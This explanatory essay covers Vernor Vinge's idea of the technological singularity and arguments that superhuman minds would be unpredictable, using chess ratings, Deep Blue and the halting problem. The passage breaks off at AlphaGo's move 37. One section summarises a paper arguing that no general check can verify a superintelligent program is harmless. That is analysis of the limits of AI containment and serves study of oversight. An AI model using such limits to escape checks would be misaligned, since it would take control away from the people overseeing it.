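# Vinge's technological singularity and the ranking of superintelligent minds

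## What Vinge meant by the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology creates minds more intelligent than any human and the models people use to forecast the future stop working. The idea in this form comes from Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician, computer scientist and novelist who taught at San Diego State University. The biographical note to *What is the Singularity?*, a reprint of his 1993 essay on the subject, lists *A Fire Upon the Deep*, *A Deepness in the Sky* and *Rainbows End* among his works that won the Hugo Award, a leading science fiction prize.

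Writers usually use "superintelligence" for a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Vinge set his threshold lower, at any intelligence greater than human, but expected superintelligence to follow soon after. Other writers use "singularity" for different things, such as the general acceleration of technology or the moment when that acceleration peaks. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature and noted that Vinge's essay mixes several of them. People who disagree about whether the singularity will happen often have different events in mind.

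### From von Neumann to Omni

The term "singularity" goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes the passage and adds that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. For Vinge, the superhuman mind was the essential thing. Without it, he wrote, we would get a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed.

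In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought, wrongly, that someone would more likely than not build one in the twentieth century.

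Good's passage makes claims about intelligence and speed. Vinge added the claim that the world after the explosion can't be forecast, an idea he came to partly as a novelist. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled first using the term on a scientific panel in 1982, where it occurred to him that once the creative impetus no longer came from humans, what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". He then wrote a column of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, which his own bibliography lists as his first publication on the subject. In it, he compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. He also wrote that an author who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

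Ten years later Vinge was still describing the same difficulty, saying that writers of technically careful science fiction felt an opaque wall across the future. Their experience is ambiguous evidence about forecasting. A novelist has to produce specific characters, machines and events that a reader can follow, which is far more than a forecaster needs, so the novelists' failure does not show that forecasting is hopeless.

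### The claims of the 1993 paper

Vinge presented the paper in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored. He argued that humanity stood on the edge of a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, and that the cause would be the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He saw four ways for it to come about:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
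- large computer networks that, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge thought that "intelligence amplification", his name for the work on networks and interfaces, was very likely a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than the awake computer for which most readers remember the paper. He reasoned that in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. He remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test then in existence. If a well-equipped scientist of 1993 could already do that, it is hard to say what would count as crossing the threshold through amplification.

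Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, mainly because computer hardware was steadily improving. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for the previous thirty years, so Vinge specified that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In notes from 2003, printed in Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, he still found the range reasonable. Whether the range looks reasonable today depends on measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research.

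Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that progress would then be much faster. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. Humans can test a "what if" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. On this analogy, a machine that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. Progress would also include creating still more intelligent minds, on a still shorter time scale. At that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

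The economist Robin Hanson thought the timing was the radical part of Vinge's claim. He wrote that most thoughtful people will grant that superhuman machines may well appear if our descendants keep improving their technology for another billion years, and that we can hardly picture their world. Vinge expected the machines within a few decades and the transformation within a few years after that. Hanson read the evolutionary analogy as a claim that progress speeds up with the processors behind it. He objected that this claim immediately runs into trouble if we measure progress as economists do, for instance by the growth of world output. Vinge had acknowledged that the transition might be slow, and Hanson thought this showed he was reasonable but didn't supply the missing analysis.

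Vinge did not regard the singularity as certain. The paper describes a future in which it never comes. At a 1992 workshop that he cites, most participants thought hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away, while a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assume, which could leave the machines of the day ten orders of magnitude short. In his 2003 notes he added what he now considered the strongest objection: people might build the hardware and fail to organise it. He gave this a half-joking name, Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law (Moore's law being the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years). On this rule the best achievable effectiveness *E* of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness *H* of the hardware beneath it:

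*E* = *k* log *H*

Each doubling of the hardware then adds the same fixed amount to *E*. If *H* grows about a billionfold, from 2¹⁰ to 2⁴⁰ in some unit, *E* only quadruples. Vinge took this scenario seriously, though he did not claim that the rule is true. In a September 1998 message in *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998), he ranked the possible futures by likelihood and put a failure to manage software complexity second, behind only a very abrupt singularity.

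Vinge regarded it as settled that if the singularity can happen, it will. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a great economic, military and even artistic advantage that a government that forbids such advances only ensures that someone else makes them first.

### What kind of failure the metaphor describes

Vinge took the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics. In his written replies to critics in 1998, he explained the metaphor as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. The slides of Vinge (2005), *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, similarly describe a singularity in mathematics as a place where some regularity is lost, and in physics as a place where the rules profoundly change.

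The function *y* = |*x*|, the distance of a number from zero, has a singularity of this sort. Someone who has seen only negative values of *x* will find that the formula *y* = −*x* fits every point. But the graph has a corner at zero, where the slope jumps from −1 to +1, and at *x* = 3 the old formula gives −3 instead of 3. The simple model breaks down at zero, even though *y* is finite everywhere and a two-part formula describes the whole curve. By contrast, *y* = 1/(*T* − *t*) grows without limit as the time *t* approaches *T*.

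Vinge said in 1998 that he was not claiming anything would become infinite, and he agreed with one of his critics that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the name "singularity". Sandberg complains that some people assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and dismiss the idea as unphysical. That objection does not apply to Vinge's singularity.

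The metaphor also supports less than Vinge sometimes wanted it to. A corner in a curve defeats the model that extends the old slope, but it doesn't rule out other models. Vinge would need a separate argument about superhuman minds to conclude that every model fails and that people before the singularity can know nothing about what comes after it.

### From "unknowable" to "less understandable"

Vinge's early descriptions of the singularity suggested that humans could not understand what came after it. In his 1983 column, he wrote that the world would pass "far beyond our understanding". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, recorded in Elon University's database of technology predictions, he said it was called the singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

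*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes how this wording was tested three years later, when Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open debate followed on a mailing list. Vinge noticed that this group mostly attacked his claim of unknowability, whereas people in earlier conversations had usually objected that nobody could build a mind equal to a human one. In his replies, he reduced his position to two points. The creation of superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and once such minds exist, progress will take forms that are "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances were.

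The second point is much weaker than the line in *Wired*. If things are completely unknowable, no one can know anything of substance about the world after the singularity, and a single well-founded forecast refutes the claim. "Less understandable" is a comparison, so it allows any number of forecasts, as long as people understand the new advances less well than they understood the old ones, and in some different way. The later claim is also narrower, because it is about forms of progress rather than "things" in general. A physicist who is sure that no superintelligence will send a signal faster than light contradicts the 1995 claim but not the 1998 one. However, the 1998 claim is less precise, since Vinge gave no measure of understanding, and "qualitatively" could cover anything from a hard new branch of science to a world in which human concepts no longer apply.

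Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who was one of the thirteen, pointed out that if nothing can be known about the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to steer towards a good post-singularity world, because nobody can tell what present choices will lead to. This doesn't follow from the weaker claim.

Vinge told Hanson that he had no decisive argument for the strong version, though his intuition still favoured it, and that over the previous five or ten years a more level-headed view had seemed increasingly plausible to him. On that view, a superhuman might be something like a person with extraordinarily good intuition, whose self-aware part is no deeper than a human intellect but is supported by an immense amount of unconscious work. Such a creature is fairly easy to imagine. Hanson said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though for some reason Vinge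 still liked the word.

### Three claims that can come apart

In a comment reprinted in Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, Bostrom distinguished at least three things that people might mean by "the singularity": superintelligence itself, very rapid technological change, and unpredictability. He called the rapid change "verticality", after the near-vertical line it would form on a graph. Each of the three can hold without the others. Vinge seemed to believe in all of them, and Bostrom asked whether they all belonged in the definition.

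Superintelligence could arrive without a singularity. For example, engineers might build one machine that far surpasses every human scientist, but it needs the output of several power stations and no one can afford another. Its best ideas in medicine and materials still need fifteen years of trials, and its owners publish its research programme a decade ahead and keep to it. The economy would then grow at its usual rate, and forecasters would be about as accurate as before.

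Life could change faster than it ever has without any mind being cleverer than a human. Suppose someone invented a factory that could make copies of itself and a fixed range of known goods, and the number of factories doubled every six months for ten years. Houses, vehicles and power plants would become almost free, but a planner could still calculate how many factories there would be the following year.

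The future of technology can be unpredictable without faster progress or superhuman minds. Suppose a world government decides by lottery each year which of a thousand research fields may receive money. Only humans produce knowledge, and it grows as slowly as before, but no one can say which technologies will exist in sixty years because that depends on future draws.

Vinge's replies show that, of the three, he cared about superintelligence. He wrote that verticality was just a plausible side effect of creating it. He also agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology, the construction of objects molecule by molecule, would not bring a singularity without superintelligence, because the design problems would grow so complex that progress would level off. Vinge therefore expected superintelligence to cause both rapid change and the loss of understanding. Each of those links needs its own support.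 Evidence that technology is accelerating does little to show whether the outcome is foreseeable, and a proof that machines can outthink people would not establish how fast the world would then change.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a similar classification on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007). He sorted people, rather than claims, into three schools and gave each school a core claim and a bolder "strong" claim.

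| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Associated with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come | Progress follows smooth curves, so one can date future inventions fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist |
| Event horizon | Minds that improve on human intelligence will make the future different in kind | The future after such minds arrive is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
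| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | The loop surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both of the other strong claims. The strong event-horizon claim is that nobody can forecast what such minds will do, and the strong explosion claim is that progress will by then have far outpaced Moore's law.

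Vinge's two points of 1998 go little further than the core claim of his school, while his remark to *Wired* makes the strong claim. Yudkowsky also set down the reasoning behind the strong claim, which the 1993 paper mostly leaves to analogy. He argued that nobody can work out what a superhuman mind will do without matching its intelligence. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To predict its moves, a person would have to play chess at its level.

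## Why a more intelligent mind might be unpredictable

Yudkowsky's point about Deep Blue is one of four arguments that humans could not predict a mind more intelligent than their own. Vinge himself relied more on an analogy with animals, and on the claim that our models of history work only while humans make the history. Computer scientists later added an argument based on a theorem about programs. The arguments have different premises and would rule out different kinds of prediction. For example, someone who can't predict a chess champion's next move may still know a good deal about how the game will go.

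### Goldfish, chimpanzees and insects

Vinge returned many times to his comparison with animals. In the mailing-list debate between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge wrote that the change would very likely be on the order of the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and added "or a goldfish" with a smiley. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A goldfish cannot predict or understand human affairs.
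2. A superhuman mind would be as far above humans as humans are above goldfish.
3. Where two gaps are equally wide, the creature on the lower side is equally helpless in both.
4. So humans could not predict or understand the affairs of a superhuman mind.

Vinge explained the first premise with a thought experiment in an interview with the podcast Geek's Guide to the Galaxy, *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012). If someone brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century, people could explain our world to him and he would catch up in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge said that earlier inventions had consequences that people did not expect but could understand, whereas what followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible".

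The experiment tests whether someone can follow an explanation, not whether they can predict something. Twain, who died in 1910, could hardly have predicted the smartphone, but he would have understood one once somebody showed him. A goldfish understands nothing about its owner, but if the owner feeds it at eight every morning, it will learn to wait near the surface at that time. So even if we are like goldfish to a superhuman mind, the comparison mainly concerns whether we could come to understand it, which depends on how general human thinking is.

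The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Vinge never argued for in detail. He offered both the chimpanzee and the goldfish in one sentence without choosing between them, and the choice matters. A chimpanzee in a zoo can learn which keeper carries the keys, when the food arrives and what mood a familiar person is in, while a goldfish learns far less. In the 1993 paper, Vinge asked what would happen a month or two after the singularity, or a day or two, and answered that he had only analogies to point to.

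Hal Finney, a software developer who took part in the 1998 debate, responded to a harsher version of the analogy, with insects in place of goldfish. He wrote that insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand us tells us little. To make the comparison fair, he replaced "understanding" with something insects can do. Their instincts embody a model of the world, which a butterfly uses to find flowers, avoid predators and respond to hunger. The fair question is whether that model works for humans in as much detail as it does for everything else.

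Finney thought it works reasonably well. Butterflies keep away from large animals, including humans, and this rule succeeds because some humans do try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside people, often while harming them, without predicting the full range of human behaviour. Finney concluded that even if we are like ants to posthuman minds, we could expect to draw some simple conclusions about how they will behave. He suggested that Hanson's reasoning from basic principles of selection and evolution might produce conclusions of this sort.

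Finney's reply refutes the claim that a much less capable creature can predict nothing, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because he picked species that did well. The Rocky Mountain locust swarmed over much of the western United States in the 1870s and died out by the early twentieth century, probably because farmers ploughed up the valleys where it laid its eggs. Nothing in a locust's model of the world corresponds to a plough. Insects also got their rules about large animals through natural selection rather than by working them out for themselves. Insects with worse rules died over many generations, and people who face a new kind of mind may not get many generations to learn.

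In *time will tell*, Marshall suggested to Vinge that the singularity might pass unnoticed, as ants fail to notice us. Vinge replied that even if the analogy was a good fit, he expected the singularity to be strikingly evident. He thought there would very likely be spectacular physical effects, and technical breakthroughs that no ordinary human understood. This is a rough prediction about the world after the singularity, of the kind Finney had in mind.

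The 1998 debate also showed that whether a mind is predictable depends on who is predicting. Michael Lorrey argued that the singularity always lies in the future, because people see further as they advance. Vinge agreed that "horizon" would be the more accurate word for a person who became greater than human. He kept "singularity" partly because "horizon" suggested past changes in technology, which the human mind's innate flexibility could accommodate. He also liked to tell of a friend in robotics who accepted everything about the singularity except its unintelligibility, arguing that the future is intelligible to anyone whose own intelligence keeps increasing along with it, as the friend intended his to do. Each observer has a prediction horizon, a point beyond which they can no longer forecast usefully, so the same superhuman mind may lie beyond one person's horizon and within another's.

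### Matching a better player

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), gave the kind of reasoning that Yudkowsky applied to Deep Blue the form of a proof by contradiction. For chess, it goes like this:

1. Suppose a weaker player can predict every move that a stronger player would make.
2. Then in any position the weaker player can work out what the stronger one would do, and play that.
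3. Someone who always plays the stronger player's moves plays as well as the stronger player.
4. But the weaker player, by assumption, does not play as well.
5. So the weaker player cannot predict every move.

The reasoning is sound as long as the weaker player predicts and plays under the same conditions, including the same time limit. A chess program that always searches to a fixed depth and has no random element will choose the same move in a given position on a new computer as on one from the 1990s, but the new computer might take a second and the old one an hour. A patient operator could therefore use the old computer to predict every move the new one will make. In a game with a clock, however, the old computer would run out of time after a few moves and lose.

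A weak player can also predict a much stronger one by using records of past play. Suppose a program with no random element has beaten a grandmaster, and a child has a written record of the game. If the grandmaster repeats his moves, the program will repeat its own, and the child can predict each one. The child still can't play at that level, because the record is useless as soon as the grandmaster plays a different move. A secretary who has worked for a brilliant scientist for twenty years may predict many of the scientist's decisions in much the same way.

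In his own version of the argument, Yampolskiy concludes that a person who could make the same decisions as a superintelligence would be as smart as one. This doesn't follow, as an old chess trick shows. A novice plays two grandmasters by post, taking white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. The novice then makes grandmaster-quality moves without knowing why they are good.

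The proof also concerns only the exact prediction of every move. An amateur could correctly predict 39 of a champion's 40 moves, miss the one that wins the game, and still be much the weaker player without contradicting the proof. Many moves are easy to guess. For example, a beginner will usually know that a player who has just lost a queen will take the opponent's queen in return if possible. An observer may also know who will win without knowing how. Yampolskiy accepts that his result allows statistical predictions that do better than chance.

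Failing to predict a player's moves does not show that the player is better. A grandmaster cannot foresee exactly how a beginner will blunder. If a player chooses among thirty legal moves by rolling a thirty-sided die, a novice and the strongest computer in the world will each guess the move correctly once in thirty times on average. The dice player is the hardest to predict and plays terribly. The matching argument does prove that a player who is better under the same conditions must sometimes choose a move that the weaker player did not expect. How often this happens, and how much it matters, depends on the game.

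### Models that assume human actors

Vinge's claim that our models must be discarded does not need any comparison with animals or chess players. It needs only the point that the usual models have people in them:

1. The models that people use to forecast history assume that the actors have roughly human abilities.
2. Once superhuman minds exist, they will drive events.
3. A model is unreliable in conditions that violate its assumptions.
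4. So the models that people use to forecast history will be unreliable once superhuman minds exist.

An economist who wants to know how many engineers a country could have in ten years can start by counting children and students, because a human engineer takes more than twenty years to grow up and train. If engineers are programs, that forecast fails even though the arithmetic is correct, because a company with enough computers to run them can add a million in an afternoon by copying files. But the economist can start a new model from the supply of computers, using the number of chip factories and the time it takes to build a new one to put some upper limit on the number of engineers.

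Science fiction writers rely on models of this kind too, and in Vinge's account the "opaque wall" that blocked their view of the future had moved closer over the years. They could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but later found that their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future. Vinge wrote that galactic empires had once seemed a post-human domain and that now, sadly, even interplanetary ones did. He had also heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects when ordinary technology could produce everything visible.

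Some writers avoided having to predict superhuman minds by keeping them out of the story. Vinge listed their devices for Marshall: a great disaster slows progress, the singularity stays invisible, or magical assumptions rule it out in certain zones of the universe. Each device lets human-scale characters drive the plot, so the writer can still rely on knowledge of human motives. Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* takes the opposite approach, following events from the 2010s into the 2070s. In *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge*, Vinge called it probably the most courageous attempt, but added that by the time the story reaches the 2070s, Stross is no longer seriously claiming that the post-singularity world would be like that.

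Vinge met this difficulty as a young writer. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls that in 1962, as a high-school senior, he wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. The plot included experiments on chimpanzees before the human trial. His younger sister told him that his summary sounded pretty dull except for the chimpanzee. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story first, as "Bookworm, Run!", and planned to write "the important story, the one with a human hero" once the first had made him famous. John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, also liked the chimpanzee and bought the story.

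Campbell rejected Vinge's proposal for a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The Lifeboat Foundation, which draws on Vinge's account in his story collection, quotes the reply as "Sorry — you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A retelling called *YouCannotWriteThatStory* gives essentially the same reply in different words and has Campbell add that he couldn't write it either. The chimpanzee in "Bookworm, Run!" has roughly human intelligence and a link to an enormous database, so Vinge could use his own mind as a guide to the animal's, but he had no such guide for a hero with more than human intelligence.

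Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) dismisses Campbell's reason as silly because he had published stories about space travel decades before NASA and about atomic bombs before 1945. The comparison is weak because a writer can describe what a bomb does without knowing how to build one, but a hero's story usually includes the hero's reasoning. A novelist can spend a month on a puzzle that a detective solves in a minute, which makes the detective look quicker than the novelist, but every idea in the book is still one the novelist was able to have. Campbell was probably right about stories told from inside a superhuman mind, but wrong if he meant to rule out stories in which ordinary people watch what such a mind does.

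In the exchange between Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan imagined human beings dissolving into an inhuman soup of thinking abilities. He wrote that science fiction writers could no longer make up stories about that world, even while an economist observed only a modest increase in national output. The economist's model would still work after the novelist's had failed. The argument from model failure is a good reason to distrust any forecast that depends on human-level actors, but one has to examine each model separately to see whether it depends on them.

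### The halting problem

Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), asked whether people could keep a superintelligence safe by checking in advance whether its program would ever harm anyone. They concluded that no general check of this kind is possible. Yampolskiy also appeals to computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot work out. The argument has three steps:

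1. A superintelligence on a computer would be a program, and one that could run any other program.
2. No procedure can determine correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will harm humans.
3. So no procedure can guarantee a correct answer for everything that a superintelligence might run.

The second premise rests on the halting problem, which goes back to work that Alan Turing published in 1936. Some programs finish and stop, while others run for ever, for instance because they repeat the same instruction endlessly. The problem is to tell, from the text of a program and its input, which of these will happen. No program can do this correctly in every case:

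1. Suppose someone has written a checker that takes any program and any input, and always answers correctly with "stops" or "runs for ever".
2. Use the checker to build a contrary program. It takes the text of a program and asks the checker what that program would do with its own text as input. If the answer is "stops", the contrary program loops for ever. If the answer is "runs for ever", it stops.
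3. Now give the contrary program its own text. If the checker answers "stops", the contrary program loops for ever, and if the checker answers "runs for ever", it stops. The checker is wrong either way.
4. So a checker that is always correct cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result about stopping to show that no perfect detector of harm can exist. Any program that is harmless in itself can be built into a longer program that runs it and then, if it finishes, does something harmful. The longer program causes harm exactly when the original one stops, so a perfect detector of harm could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

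This proof does not depend on the program being intelligent. If the harmful act is replaced with printing the letter A, the same steps prove that no program can always tell whether another program will ever print the letter A. Even very simple programs can be hard to predict. A few lines of code can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Knowing whether this program ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and remained unsolved for more than 250 years. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine with a table of only ten instructions that runs for 47,176,870 steps and then stops. Mathematicians did not prove until 2024 that no machine of the same size runs longer before stopping.

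Intelligent programs, on the other hand, can be easy to predict. If a timer switches a superintelligence off after an hour, anyone can predict that it will stop. The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it doesn't show how hard any particular program is to predict.

It also applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer with *n* bits of memory and no outside input has only 2ⁿ possible states. If it follows fixed rules and runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same cycle forever. In principle, then, waiting long enough will always show whether it stops. In practice, this is hopeless even for 300 bits, since 2³⁰⁰ is about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But that is a limit on the predictor's time, and it holds however intelligent the program is.

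These results also do not establish a ranking in which each mind can predict the minds below it but none above it. A superintelligence that is an ordinary program could not write a perfect halting checker, even for programs no more intelligent than a pocket calculator. Mathematicians do study a hierarchy of hypothetical machines, each of which can solve the halting problem for the machines below it. But even the first level above ordinary computers requires a machine that can do something no program can, and Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence is a program.

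Weather is also hard to predict, but it isn't intelligent. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a run of a simple computer weather model with 0.506 in place of 0.506127. After a few simulated months, the new run no longer resembled the old one. Small measurement errors also grow in forecasts of the real atmosphere. If they double every two days, making measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend useful forecasts by about ten doublings, or twenty days.

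When a much stronger chess player does something unexpected, the weaker player nearly always ends up worse off. Unexpected weather, by contrast, is sometimes better than an honest forecaster predicted and sometimes worse, because the weather has no goals.

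## Predicting an outcome without predicting the actions

Unlike the weather, a chess champion has a goal, and an observer who knows that goal can often predict how the game will end without being able to predict the moves. Yudkowsky described this kind of prediction in two 2008 essays. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a reference site for which he wrote much of the material on AI, names it after Vinge. The more capable an observer thinks an agent is, the less confident the observer is of predicting its exact actions and the more confident of predicting their outcome. The article presents this as a rejection of the view that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves.

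Knowing an agent's goal makes us more confident about the outcome, even though the matching argument makes us less confident about its actions. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov plays better than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To guess what either man will play, he can only look for the best move he can find himself, so he makes the same guess for both. His belief changes only his forecast of the result, making him assign a higher probability to Kasparov winning. Kasparov might lose, so the forecast can turn out wrong and therefore has some content.

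"Kasparov wins" is a very coarse forecast, though. A player with thirty legal moves at each of forty turns has about 10⁵⁹ sequences of moves to choose from, and the forecast only places the game in one of three enormous groups (wins, draws and losses).

### The rating gap and the result

The Elo rating system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, puts numbers on this kind of confidence. Each player has a rating based on past results. If the stronger player's rating is *d* points higher, that player's expected score *E* in a single game, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, is

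*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is 0.76.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Points the weaker player can expect from 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 24 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 9 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 1 |

The expected score is an average, not the chance of winning. A score of 0.76 could come from 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses in a hundred games. Still, an amateur can be nearly certain of losing to someone rated 800 points higher, and much surer than against someone rated 200 points higher, despite being no better at guessing the stronger opponent's moves.

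The formula gives a forecast only for players whose past results are a fair guide to their next game. It also assumes that one number can measure a player's strength, which fails if player A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

### How often weaker players guess the move

When Yudkowsky guesses Kasparov's move, he picks the move he would make himself. The same holds for any player who has no other information about a stronger one. So how often weak and strong players choose the same move is a rough measure of how well weak players can predict strong ones.

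In 2020, while building Maia, a set of chess programs that imitate people, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues compared the moves of amateurs on the website Lichess with the choices of Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. The amateurs chose the same move as Stockfish in roughly a third of positions when they were rated around 1100, and in roughly two-fifths when they were rated around 1900. They were trying to win timed games, and might have matched Stockfish's moves somewhat more often if they had been trying to guess them. Some of the agreement comes from positions in which only one move makes sense.

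An amateur who guesses two moves in five correctly has about a one in ten thousand chance of guessing ten in a row, if each guess is independent. The same amateur could predict the result of a game against Stockfish with almost no risk of being wrong.

Stockfish predicts amateurs just as badly if it simply names its own best move, because agreement is mutual. A better forecast needs a model of human error. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan describes his in *Time and Difficulty* (2024). It converts the values that strong programs assign to the legal moves into probabilities that a player of limited rationality will choose each one.

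Maia learns human error from examples instead. The researchers trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in one rating band, from 1100 up to 1900. The versions matched the human's move between about 46 and 52 per cent of the time, and each did best on players near the strength it had learned from. A version trained on weaker players lost only a few percentage points of accuracy on stronger ones. This offers limited hope of predicting a superhuman mind, because Maia chiefly models human players, whose habits overlap a great deal from one rating band to the next, and it had millions of their games to learn from.

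Results in the board game Go are similar. In 2014 Chris Maddison and colleagues trained a network that picked the human expert's move in 55 per cent of positions, about as often as a strong amateur (6 dan) did. These studies do not measure how well a person can guess the moves of a generally superhuman mind, since nobody has had one to test.

### Surprise from a strong player and from a random one

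An observer who can't predict Deep Blue's moves still has more reason to fear it than to fear a machine that moves at random. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. In each position, the observer states how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue draws its move at random with those probabilities. On any single turn, the observer has the same expectations of both programs, but they expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

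Suppose, for example, that ten times in a game the observer sees two moves that look equally good and gives each a probability of one half, but one wins and the other loses. Deep Blue searches far enough to find the winning move every time. RandomBlue in effect tosses a coin, and its chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024. The observer's probabilities were reasonable for both programs on every turn, but they left out the fact that Deep Blue's choices all favor winning. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out which move wins and would put all the probability on it for Deep Blue. Real observers give each move one half because they can't do that calculation.

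Yudkowsky had used the same device in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), with an imitator of Kasparov in place of RandomBlue. He remarked that the imitator would sometimes open with a dreadful move that the real Kasparov would never make. Commenters replied that if he thought Kasparov would never make the move, he should have given it a probability of zero, and then the imitator would never make it either. They were right about his remark, but the imitator would still play poorly. An observer who can't always tell a bad move from a deep one might reasonably give each of thirty bad moves a probability of one in a thousand. The imitator would then make a bad move on 3 per cent of its turns, and would have about a 70 per cent chance of making at least one in forty turns.

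Another commenter noted that the observer can also be sure of the result against RandomBlue, an opponent that moves at random, because the observer will win. The two opponents differ in who benefits from an unexpected move. If Deep Blue makes one, it is probably a good move that the observer missed, whereas RandomBlue's surprises are probably just bad moves.

### Pinballs, thermostats and drivers

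Yudkowsky's other example in *Belief in Intelligence* is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any given junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He would be equally confident if the friend lived in a different part of the city and took a completely different route.

One reader replied that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers either, though everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and asked whether gravity was "really such a genius". Another answered that someone who knows the chances of the ball going left or right at each bumper can derive that it reaches the bottom, whereas knowing the chances of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to derive that he wins, as the randomised imitator shows. Obstacles also reveal a difference, since a ball that meets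 a barrier stays there, while a driver who meets a closed road tries another.

A thermostat is a harder case, because it does respond to obstacles. Another commenter observed that a person who sets one to 20 °C can predict the room's temperature for months without knowing when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The commenter saw nothing strange in this. The result is predictable because the system adjusts its actions to produce it.

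Vingean uncertainty seems to combine an ability to predict an outcome from an agent's goals with an inability to predict the agent's actions because it is smarter than the forecaster. The two need not go together, since forecasting from goals works for thermostats, taxi drivers and grandmasters, and doesn't require a smarter agent. A taxi passenger can't predict the driver's turns because he lacks a map. With a map and traffic reports, he could probably predict most of them. A chess player facing Deep Blue can see the whole board but still can't predict its moves, because he can't work out their consequences. If a superhuman mind told people everything it knew about a situation, only this inability to work out consequences would remain.

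### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In an essay on the match's most famous move, Menick explains that Go is hard to calculate because there are so many possible moves and because the value of a stone at any given moment is hard to judge.

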